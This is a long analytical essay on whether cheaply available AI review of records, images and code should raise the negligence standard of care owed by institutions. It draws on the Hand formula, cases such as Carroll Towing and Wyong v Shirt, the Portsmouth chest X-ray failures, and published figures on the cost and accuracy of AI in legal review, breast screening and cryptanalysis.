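# Should cheap AI review raise the standard of care that institutions owe?

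## What is a standard of care, and where does the cost of checking enter it?

A standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of someone in a given position, such as a surgeon, a landlord or a bank. Anyone who causes harm by falling below it may have to pay for that harm under the law of negligence. The level required depends partly on what more caution would have cost. Institutions that hold far more records than their staff can read have long relied on this. When asked why nobody noticed an odd payment or a shadow on a scan, they use the burden defence, which is that fuller checking was impractical or would have cost too much. AI systems can now read records, images and code for a small fraction of what human readers cost, so this defence should be reconsidered.

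A case at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, illustrates the defence. In late 2015 staff X-rayed an emergency patient's chest, and ten months later another X-ray showed advanced lung cancer. Pickover (2017) reported in *NHS radiology to be reviewed after hospital causes 'significant harm'* that inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, could not tell from the notes whether the doctor who ordered the first X-ray had missed the disease or had never looked. In a similar case, which HSJ's *Patient deaths and “significant harm” after radiology failings at Portsmouth Hospitals Trust* dates to 2014, a junior doctor saw nothing wrong on a film. A radiologist reviewed the film a year later and thought the abnormality was evident.

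No radiologist had read either film at the time, which was in line with policy. In 2007 the radiology department, short of staff, stopped reporting on chest X-rays ordered by respiratory doctors, since they could read the films themselves. Over the next eight years it extended the arrangement to other hospital doctors, including juniors who told inspectors that they did not feel competent to read the films. In the year to March 2017, according to Pickover, 26,345 chest X-rays went without formal review by a radiologist or any suitably trained clinician.

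The hospital trust then reviewed a backlog of 30,221 films and found four more patients who had suffered severe or significant harm. HSJ's *Patients suffered severe harm caused by delays reviewing chest x-rays* reported in 2018 that a consultancy, Verita, had examined the 2007 decision and called it "justifiable, particularly in light of the huge resource constraints". The Royal College of Radiologists disagreed, as the practice went against its recommendations. Verita's main argument was that the number of harmed patients stayed within the accepted error rate of a qualified radiologist, 3.5 to 5 per cent. That comparison is poor because the error rate counts misread films, most of which may hurt nobody, and a radiologist who misreads one film in twenty-five still reads the other twenty-four correctly. The resource argument is harder to dismiss. The trust's medical director estimated that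 closing the gap would take four more trained readers, at a time when hospitals across the country were struggling to fill radiology posts.

### The four elements of negligence

Verita was not deciding a lawsuit. A patient who sued would have to establish a duty (the hospital owed this person care), a breach (its conduct fell below the standard of care), causation (proper care would have prevented the harm) and a loss. Lawyers often split causation in two, asking separately whether the harm was too remote a consequence of the breach.

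Cheap review matters mostly to breach, because judges deciding breach consider what the defendant could have done and what it would have cost. It also matters to causation, because the claimant has to show that someone who read the record would have found the problem in time to make a difference. That is why it counted so heavily at Portsmouth that a radiologist could see the abnormality on the older film. Duty usually depends on the relationship between the parties, but cost can matter there too. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California judges have counted the burden on the defendant among the factors that decide whether a duty exists, as Grady (2019) explains in *The American Negligence Rule*.

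### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

The best-known account of how cost enters breach comes from a case about a barge attendant who was absent when he should have been keeping watch. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour for the United States government, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. The crew of a tug, the *Carroll*, had come to pull a barge out of the next tier. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines to their satisfaction and cast off a line that joined the two tiers. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was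 aboard to discover the leak and tell them. She soon dumped her cargo and sank. The bargee later made up a story to explain his absence.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, should carry part of its own loss. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

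B < P × L

This is the Hand formula, though Hand put no figures into it. He noted that the risk grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and he counted more than money as a burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that on a short January day in wartime, with barges constantly moving in and out, Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night. He thought custom, meaning what others in the same trade ordinarily do, might settle that, although fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper*, he had refused to let custom excuse the owners of ill-equipped tugs.

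He also treated breach and causation as separate questions. The tug's men would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and Conners recovered in full for the damage done by the propeller. But a man on board would have noticed the leak and called for help, so Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The precaution in *Carroll Towing* was therefore a kind of checking, and B was the cost of keeping someone on board to do it.

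Put this way, the formula invites an all-or-nothing comparison, with the whole cost of a precaution on one side and the whole expected loss on the other. Economists prefer a marginal version, because care comes in degrees. On that version a defendant owes the next unit of care as long as it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

ΔB < ΔP × L

Here ΔB is the extra cost and ΔP is the resulting fall in the probability of harm. The defendant adds care until the two sides are equal. At that point, the sum of the cost of care and the expected cost of accidents is also at its lowest. Grady finds that American judges make the same comparison in actual judgments. One of their most common reasons for rejecting a claim is that the additional precaution would have cost more than the additional safety was worth.

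For anyone with a large archive, the marginal version is the one that matters. Suppose a bank already checks the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Whether it should also read the rest depends on the fraud it would find in them, not on the fraud it already catches, and each of those remaining payments carries less risk. So an institution can leave most of its records unread and still have taken all the care it owed. Verita's defence of Portsmouth makes most sense in these terms, because an hour that a radiologist spent on plain chest films was an hour not spent on the CT and MRI scans that the department had prioritised.

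### Weighing without a formula

English and Australian judges consider much the same things without using algebra. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball over a fence whose top stood seventeen feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone outside her home, nearly a hundred yards away. A neighbour remembered five or six balls reaching his house or yard in thirty years. The House of Lords found that the club had not been negligent. The accident was foreseeable, but so unlikely that a reasonable person would not have done more to prevent it.

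The case supports only part of the proposition for which people often cite it, that courts weigh risk against the burden of precautions. Lord Reid was willing to consider how likely a blow was and how badly it might hurt someone, but not how hard it would be to prevent. If people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, they should not play there at all. He did consider the burden fifteen years later, in the Privy Council's *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, where he said that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it.

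The Australian test explicitly counts the burden of taking precautions. Mr Shirt, an inexperienced water-skier, took a council's "deep water" sign to mean that the water in front of it was deep. He had an accident there that left him quadriplegic, and a jury found for him. The High Court of Australia upheld the verdict with one judge dissenting, as LawLife's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt (1980) 146 CLR 40* recounts. Under Mason J's judgment in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), the court first asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury. If so, it asks what that person would have done about it, given the size of the risk, its probability, the "expense, difficulty and inconvenience" of acting, and any conflicting responsibilities. The last two factors closely fit the position of a short-staffed radiology department.

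The High Court has since confirmed this approach in a case about a man named Dederer, who had ignored a road authority's signs. Mondaq's *High Court confirms that a defendant need only exercise reasonable care* explains that a defendant therefore discharges the duty by taking reasonable care, even if harm follows. Lawyers have begun to apply the same weighing to AI. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, use it to argue that a responsible director could not deploy an autonomous AI agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority.

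### Do courts really do the sum?

Courts seldom apply the Hand formula literally, and American jurors in negligence cases do not hear about it at all. New York's standard instruction refers to the care that "a reasonably prudent person would have used under the same circumstances", and other states use similar words. *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, which a judge decides without a jury. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, does list the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors. But Grady considers it an academic mistake to think that juries apply the formula, which Richard Posner made popular in the 1970s.

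According to Grady, the formula sets an upper limit on the precautions a jury may demand. Judges use cost-benefit reasoning to throw out claims, and overturn verdicts, that would require precautions costing more than they save. Within that limit, the jury has almost complete discretion. It may find a surgeon liable for leaving a sponge inside a patient, or it may forgive the lapse, even though counting sponges costs almost nothing. If this is right, cheaper checking raises the limit on what an American jury may demand of an institution but doesn't oblige any jury to demand more.

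*Adams v. Bullock* (1919), which Grady discusses at length, applied the ceiling well before Hand wrote down his formula. A twelve-year-old boy crossing a bridge in Dunkirk, New York, swung an eight-foot wire over the side, touched a trolley company's live cable and was burned. A jury found for him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the state's highest court, set the verdict aside because nobody could have predicted an accident at that spot rather than any other on the route, and a trolley wire cannot work if it is insulated. His contrast with electric light wires, which a company can insulate, is the older authority closest to the argument about AI review. Failing to guard against even a remote chance of harm from those wires might be negligent, he reasoned, because "Facility of protection may impose a duty to protect."

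Many legal philosophers object to describing reasonable care as arithmetic, because they see it as a judgement about what people owe one another. If a hospital saves money by skipping a check and a patient is diagnosed late as a result, they argue, weighing the saving against the harm treats the hospital and the patient as one party. Some critics add that juries can't be applying a test they are never told about. Gregory Keating takes a middle position, arguing that courts should start from costs and benefits and then require somewhat more precaution than that comparison supports.

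Grady answers the point about juries by saying that the formula governs what judges will let them do. As for the moral point, courts cannot avoid comparing harms, because precautions hurt people too. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a storm brought a power line down on a telephone wire, and the noise left a woman who was on the telephone with lasting trauma. She argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung mesh baskets beneath them. The New Hampshire Supreme Court had to choose between protecting telephone users and protecting people in the street. It rejected her argument because either measure would have kept a fallen line live for longer and put people in the street at greater risk of electrocution.

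The disagreement matters less for cheap review than it might seem to. Nearly everyone in it gives burden some weight, and so must accept that a lighter burden is a weaker excuse. They differ over how much weaker. On Keating's view, an institution would owe more checking at any given price, and Lord Reid's remark about cricket would rule out the excuse altogether where the risk was substantial. A court is also unlikely to adopt a general rule that institutions must use AI review, or that they need not. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported technology cases and found that judges almost never treat compliance with a technical standard as conclusive, but look at the particular defendant, the particular risk and what people knew at the time.

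### Why checking a sample became normal

When a person has to read each item, exhaustive review (checking every one) costs about twice as much for twice as many items. Sampling means checking only some items, chosen at random or by risk. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains and hardly at all on the size of the pile, so sampling did not become more expensive as archives grew, while exhaustive review did. An auditor who draws 400 invoices at random can estimate the share that contain errors to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the company issued ten thousand invoices or ten million.

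The auditor learns from a sample how common errors are, but a sample is a poor way to find a particular bad item. Suppose Portsmouth had drawn 400 films at random from its backlog of 30,221, and that each of the four harmed patients had one film in the backlog. The chance that the sample included none of those four films would have been about 95%. Sampling by risk works better if the institution knows where the risk lies. Portsmouth's policy was a crude version of this. Radiologists went on reading films ordered by family doctors, nurses and physiotherapists, as well as all films of children, and left the rest to the doctors who had ordered them. The policy failed because the department had misjudged whom it could rely on to read films.

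Some reasons for not checking everything have little to do with wages. In 2000 the Federal Court of Australia considered a statutory product liability claim by a consumer who had caught hepatitis A from oysters. The only test for the virus destroyed the oyster, and a clean sample did not show that the others were safe. Human readers also make mistakes, so even a complete check misses some problems. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Patients being harmed due to repeated mistakes in reading scans* (2025) reports that the ombudsman had upheld or partly upheld more than 40 complaints about the reading of scans in England over the previous four years. Doctors' failure to identify an abnormality was among the most common causes. And where every institution is short of readers, there may be no agreed minimum level of checking. After Portsmouth, the Care Quality Commission asked every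 English acute and community trust about its backlog, and its *Radiology review* found wide variation and few national standards for comparison.

Most of these arguments still depend on the scarcity of trained people, which has begun to change. By July 2022 the Portsmouth trust was trying out software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Its imaging systems manager told Digital Health that he only had to ask the supplier to set up the trial (*Portsmouth Hospitals trials AI application for lung cancer detection*, 2022). Such software may not help patients by itself. In a later trial, moving suspicious X-rays up the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. But four more trained readers are no longer the only way to get every film looked at. If an institution can have all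 its records read for very little money, should the law still excuse it for leaving an important one unread?

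## How cheap and how reliable is AI review in 2026?

AI review has cut the human hours spent on checking far more than the cost. In one recent comparison, a legal review that took 24 people 1,123 hours took one lawyer 18 hours with AI. But buyers of such reviews still pay perhaps half as much per document as they would for human readers, and at one Swedish hospital's prices, the licence fee for mammogram software cancels out the savings on radiologists' time. How much AI review helps an institution therefore depends partly on whether it is short of money or trained people.

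### Legal documents

Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and finding them in a company's files is often the largest expense in a complex case. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways of doing this search, using 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document counted as relevant only if it showed someone obeying, breaking or recklessly disregarding American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In *Gen AI TAR*, a generally sceptical commentary, Cameron accepts that applying this test took real legal judgement.

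One lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, which then labelled every document. A 24-person team did a conventional review, reading documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software. An expert then read 1,000 randomly chosen documents, without knowing how either review had labelled them, and found 73 relevant ones. The AI had flagged 87.7% of those 73 and the team 64.4% (this share is called sensitivity or, by lawyers, recall). But only 28.6% of all the documents the AI flagged were relevant, compared with 39.2% of the team's. These figures imply that the AI wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents (its false alarm rate) and the team about 8%.

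Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and found that the two reviews had counted documents differently. In the conventional review, a document counted as found only if the software picked it and a contract lawyer then agreed, whereas the AI's picks counted without anyone's agreement. When Cormack and Grossman required a lawyer's agreement in both reviews, sensitivity was 64% for the conventional review and 59.5% for the AI. When they counted the software's picks alone in both, the figures were 97.2% and 88%, although the conventional software reached that figure only after lawyers had read most of the collection. An older method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions, did about as well as the AI and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. They have an interest in that result, but anyone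 can check it against Redgrave's data. If they are right, much of the saving in labour was available ten years ago, and the burden defence was already weaker in this field than most people assumed.

All these figures measure agreement with one expert, and lawyers disagree a great deal about relevance. Of the documents that either the expert or the contract lawyers marked relevant, both marked only about a third. Redgrave showed the expert the AI's reasons for flagging some documents he had rejected. The expert changed his mind about ten of them and called six more borderline. Cameron observes that nobody can tell whether those reasons were right or merely convincing, because no second expert judged the same documents.

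Other tests of legal review support the same conclusion but have similar weaknesses. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues) compared aiR's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. aiR caught 89% of the documents it should have flagged, and 85% of its flags were right, but its results were less consistent when it had to sort documents by legal issue. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models wrongly answered that a contract contained no relevant clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 1.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5% and two versions of GPT-4.1 7%, while one small model exceeded 30%. Newer models have replaced all of these. Another small model never made the mistake, but neither would a model that always quoted something, so the measure means little without a false alarm rate.

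The lowest prices come from *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with lawyers and billing specialists at checking lawyers' invoices. Lawyers took between 194 and 316 seconds per invoice, and the fastest model took 3.6. Human review cost $4.27 per invoice on average, and the models cut that by 99.97%, to roughly a tenth of a cent. On individual invoice lines, the best models reached an F-score of 81%, compared with 43% for the best human group. The F-score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the accuracy figures. The price is easier to believe because it is little more than the cost of the computing.

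Institutions that buy AI review as a service pay much more than that. In the winter of 2025–26, ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) asked 53 people in the industry about market prices. For human review, the most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00 per document. Most of those who could name a price for AI review put it between $0.11 and $0.50. Epiq (2026), a large supplier, lists a price of £0.37 per document for British public bodies.

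At the survey's prices, human review of a million documents would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. AI review would cost between $110,000 and $500,000. If the AI flagged 22% of the documents, as it did in Redgrave's test, paying people to check those would add $110,000 to $220,000. The total would be about 45% to 70% of the cost of human review, so the saving would be large, but review would not be almost free.

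### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Sweden's MASAI trial is the only randomised trial of AI in breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomised 105,934 women either to that double reading or to a system in which software scored each mammogram for risk, assigned it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

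The MASAI trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round was due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse by the trial's criterion. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports radiologists using AI but provides little evidence about AI alone.

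Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains, though not from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after radiologists began using AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the share of women called back was almost the same.

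These results may not carry over to another hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies from 2015 to 2025 in which software read mammograms by itself. Average accuracy was 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the predicted range for a new site was 0.73 to 0.96. The year and design of the studies did not explain the spread. A hospital therefore has to test the software on its own patients before relying on it, which takes time and expert readers.

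The software is not especially cheap either. A radiologist at Linköping University Hospital costs €79 an hour and reads 29 women's mammograms in that time, so each reading costs €2.70. The AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) modelled 1,000 women whom the hospital screened every two years from the age of 40 to 74. In the model, AI removed 11,810 human readings, which saved €20,703, but the licence cost €20,840.

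Lyth and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI would save €59,320 overall, mainly because treating cancers found earlier costs less. That now looks too optimistic, because their model assumed that AI would roughly halve the rate of interval cancers, and MASAI later found a fall of only 12%, which may be due to chance. The stronger argument for AI in screening is that it saves radiologists' time, since many hospitals cannot hire enough radiologists whatever they pay.

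The same argument applies to the chest X-rays that went unread at Portsmouth. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed studies of software that clears normal X-rays without a human reader. The software's average sensitivity was 97.8%, while radiologists' ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. On average, the software could clear 42% of X-rays. Software that performed as well at Portsmouth would have cut the year's 26,345 unreviewed X-rays to about 15,000. The trust might have needed two or three extra readers instead of four, although the remaining X-rays would have been harder to read.

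*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models screening in which AI reads the images with no human reader. In the model, AI alone missed 85 cancers, against 144 with conventional reading. It also produced 4,097 false positives, and follow-up tests for these women raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars.

### Getting it right every time

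An exhaustive review includes thousands of dull, easy items, and software that usually gets them right will still get some wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. It put 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, to 18 models six times each. The questions were grouped in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated that these five models would answer all four variants in a set correctly, four times each, 85.8% of the time on average.

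The human score in the study was 90.8%, but that was for one person answering once, not sixteen times, and the best models did better on the comparable measure. The questions were ones that earlier models had sometimes failed, so the scores are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary invoices or emails. The pattern of errors is more useful. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model on scans or photographs. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and running a review again would not correct those errors.

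Consistency also costs money. At a low reasoning setting, which uses less computing, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, so spending more on reasoning would not have helped much there. The smallest models in the study had overall consistency scores of 18.6% and 25.6%, far below the best ones. An argument for a higher standard of care should use the price and accuracy of the same model at the same setting.

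Having several models read the same file can still leave errors that all of them miss. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 annual reports that American companies had filed with their securities regulator. The models looked for covenant thresholds, which are financial limits that a borrower has promised a lender it will respect. Gun then had other models read a sample of the filings in full. When all four original models had flagged a filing, the full reading confirmed them in 138 of 140 cases. When all four had found nothing, the full reading found a threshold in about one filing in twenty. Gun estimates that all four missed one in eight of the filings that had a threshold, which would mean that no single model found more than about 88% of them.

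All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the models shared. Keyword rules selected which passages to send to the models, about an eighth of a typical document, and some of the missed thresholds were in passages that were never sent. Others were of a kind that the instructions did not ask for. A company using such a system could honestly tell a court that AI had checked every filing, although the AI had read only a small part of each one. Adding a fifth model would not help, but sending the whole document might, at a higher price.

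### Looking for flaws that experts missed

The reviews described so far check many items for something fairly simple. AI has recently become good at examining a single item in depth too. HAWK is a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a flaw in it after about 60 hours. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the model, puts the cost at roughly $100,000. The attack cuts the effective key size in half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break.

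A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), adds that the demonstration used a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. The post also notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes the result more relevant to the standard of care, because it suggests that human reviewers could have found the flaw if they had spent longer looking in the right place.

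$100,000 is a low price for this kind of work, less than a company would pay to employ a senior cryptographer for a year. But the same money would pay for AI to read at least 200,000 legal documents at the survey's prices, and no institution could spend that much on every component of its software. A bank might reasonably spend it on the system that authorises payments but not on the one that books meeting rooms.

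It is also hard to know how far to trust a clean result from such a review. In the HAWK project, one AI agent dismissed the idea that eventually worked as infeasible, while another pursued it. In a second project, the model looked for attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and at first reported nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for something new. Anthropic describes successful searches, so a software company cannot use them to estimate how many flaws a similar search would miss or how many false leads its engineers would have to follow.

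### The cost of what comes after

The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because it runs as a program, and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Findings in other fields also vary in how easy they are to confirm. An engineer can run a suspected software exploit on a test machine, and an accountant can compare a doubtful invoice with the contract. But when AI flags a mistake in the reasoning of a scientific paper, someone who understands the subject usually has to work through the argument.

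Even in software, where confirming a flag is often easy, Anthropic says models now find so many bugs that the usual human processes for sorting, verifying and fixing them are struggling to keep up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science. It says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the many AI-generated ideas to come, and that peer review will need new approaches to cope. Similarly, litigators say they get the important documents sooner but still have to decide what to do with them (Karp, *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, 2026).

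In breast screening, Linköping pays €370.80 each time it calls a woman back for more tests. With a false alarm rate of 1.5%, needless recalls cost about €5.60 for every healthy woman screened, twice the price of a radiologist's reading. The MASAI trial suggests that AI need not increase this cost, though it did not reduce it.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when what an institution is looking for is rare. If one in 10,000 payments at a bank were fraudulent and the bank's software had MASAI's false alarm rate, the bank would get about 150 false alarms for every fraudulent payment, even if the software caught every fraud. Investigating the flagged payments could cost more than the fraud, although having the software read all the payments would cost almost nothing.

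Some of the expense comes before the AI review begins. ComplexDiscovery's respondents most often reported paying $250 to $350 an hour for a specialist to collect data from computers and phones, and $25 to $75 per gigabyte to convert it into a searchable form. The AI then can't process some files, so a person has to handle them. Nearly 40% of respondents did not know how their contracts priced these files.

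An institution also has to find out whether the review worked. Redgrave's conventional team ran the standard quality check, which samples the documents that a review has set aside, and got a sensitivity of 100%. The true figure was 64%, because the check could not detect relevant documents that lawyers had read and wrongly rejected. An expert discovered this by reading 1,000 random documents, and the estimate for the AI still had a margin of several points either way. A sample of that size was enough because 7% of the documents were relevant, so the expert found 73 of them. If only one in 10,000 had been relevant, the expert would have had to read about 730,000 documents to find as many. So institutions that fear a rare item, which a sample would miss, have the most reason to want exhaustive review but will also find it hardest to show that their AI catches that item.

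### Which kinds of checking have become cheap?

AI review is cheap and reliable for digital text when the question is clear, the problem is fairly common and a person can dismiss a wrong flag in a minute or two. Sorting documents for relevance, checking invoices against billing rules and looking for a missing clause in a contract all meet these conditions. A company that runs the models itself may pay a very small fraction of the old price, and one that buys the service may pay about half.

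The premise that AI review is cheap and reliable holds in part for medical images. Software can help hospitals cope with a shortage of radiologists and, in breast screening, help radiologists find more cancers. But hospitals save little on reading the images, and the MASAI trial kept a radiologist involved in every case. The premise also holds in part for security review, because an intensive search is now affordable for the most critical systems if the owner has people to fix what it finds.

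The premise fails where the problem is very rare and each flag needs a long investigation. Fraud in a large bank's payments is an example, if the false alarm rate is similar to that of breast screening. The premise also fails for much scientific work, where an expert may need weeks to confirm an error that a model found in days, and for records that the institution can't yet get into a form that software can read, even if reading them would cost little.

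## If checking gets cheaper, does the duty to check grow?

The argument that it does has three steps:

1. An institution owes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
2. AI has cut the cost of checking records.
3. So institutions now owe many checks that the law used to excuse.

In *Will AI-Powered Checks Spell the End of ‘Compliance Theater?’*, Kotur (2025) concludes, "When comprehensive checking becomes cheaper than selective checking, the old bargain dissolves." Kotur runs a company that sells AI to compliance teams, but the argument mostly holds regardless of who makes it. It supports a duty to check more, though not a duty to check everything. Whether the duty exists usually depends much more on the cost of dealing with what the AI flags than on the price of the AI.

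### Does an institution owe every cheap precaution?

Step 1 is the Hand formula. American juries may forgive an institution that fails it, but judges are less forgiving. Judges decide negligence suits against the federal government without a jury, and Grady lists several such cases in which leaving a clamp or a sponge inside a patient was negligent as a matter of law. Step 1 therefore describes a claim against a federal veterans' hospital better than a claim against a private hospital.

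Courts do not require every cheap precaution. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.* (1856), a water company's hydrant system failed in exceptional cold and flooded a house. The company's workers could have prevented the flood at very little cost by cleaning the ice off the hydrant plugs. The court still set aside a verdict for the householder because nobody had enough experience of such a system in such weather to foresee the danger.

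An institution with a large archive can rarely make that excuse, since a modest random sample will show how common errors are. AI review also produces its own evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses needed for the Hand formula, which courts otherwise have to guess. The paper is about AI developers, but a bank whose software has scored a payment as risky is in much the same position.

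### The cost of checking 95,000 more files

An example shows how far step 2 goes. An institution handles 100,000 files a year, and 100 of them contain an error that costs a customer $20,000 if nobody notices it. Human review costs $40 per file. The institution already reviews the riskiest 5,000 files, which contain 40 of the errors. The example assumes that the institution has a duty to protect its customers from this kind of loss, though courts do not always accept such a duty when the loss is purely financial.

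Reviewing the other 95,000 files by hand would cost $40 each, or $3.8 million in total. They contain 60 errors, so a perfect review would prevent $1.2 million of loss, or about $13 per file. The institution does not owe this check, because it would cost more than the loss it could prevent.

AI can read the same files for $0.50 each, or $47,500 in total. It catches 48 of the 60 errors, and those 48 would have cost customers $960,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the files that have no errors. A person then has to read all 4,795 flagged files at $40 each, which adds $191,800. The total cost is $239,300, about a quarter of the loss prevented, so the institution now has a duty to check.

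The AI has picked out files that are worth a careful human reading, but it hasn't made that reading cheaper. About one in 100 flagged files contains an error, compared with one in 125 of the 5,000 high-risk files the institution already reads. If it is worth spending $40 to read each of those high-risk files, it is also worth spending $40 to read each flagged one.

The table shows how far each assumption can move, with the others unchanged, before the check stops paying for itself.

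| Assumption | In the example | The check stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Price of AI review per file | $0.50 | above about $8.10 |
| Cost of confirming a flag | $40 | above about $190 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | above about 24% |
| Loss from a missed error | $20,000 | below about $5,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | below about 20% |
| Errors in the unread files | 60 | below 15 |

At $4,000 per error, for instance, the review would prevent $192,000 of loss and cost $239,300, so the institution would not owe it.

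The price of the AI matters least. It could rise sixteenfold without changing the result, and if the AI were free, the highest tolerable false alarm rate would rise only from 24% to 25%. Follow-up makes up 80% of the total cost. At a false alarm rate of 17%, which Redgrave's test of legal review implies, the total would rise to about $695,000, leaving the institution much less margin. The AI's price matters about as much as the cost of follow-up only when false alarms are rare. At the 1.5% rate of the Swedish mammogram trial, follow-up would cost about $59,000, not much more than the AI.

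Kotur gives a similar commercial example. Checking a mortgage file used to take two or three hours and now takes 12 minutes, four for the software and eight for a person. If the original check cost $40, the person's eight minutes would cost about $2 per file, four times the price of the AI in the example.

Institutions can also lower the follow-up cost by reorganising the work. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) modelled legal reviews done in one phase and in two. One phase was cheaper when every document and phase cost the same to review, but when costs differed, two phases could be up to 60% cheaper. An institution that pleads the burden defence should therefore expect to be asked whether it chose an expensive way to do the work. For instance, it could have a stronger model reread the 4,795 flagged files for $5 each. If that model cleared nine in ten of the false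 flags and none of the real ones, follow-up would fall from $191,800 to about $45,000.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that directors may one day meet their duties without having specialists double-check a tool that outperforms them, just as nobody checks a calculator by hand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a person remains accountable, so having another AI do the verification only gives a person something else to verify. It adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so verifying very accurate output can cost more.

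The warning about inspectors, unlike the calculator comparison, fits a review in which 99 flags in 100 are wrong, because someone who has dismissed 99 false flags may well dismiss the real one too. Even if the readers in this example wrongly dismissed half of the 48 real errors, the review would still prevent $480,000 of loss, twice what it cost.

### A bank that stopped examining small cheques

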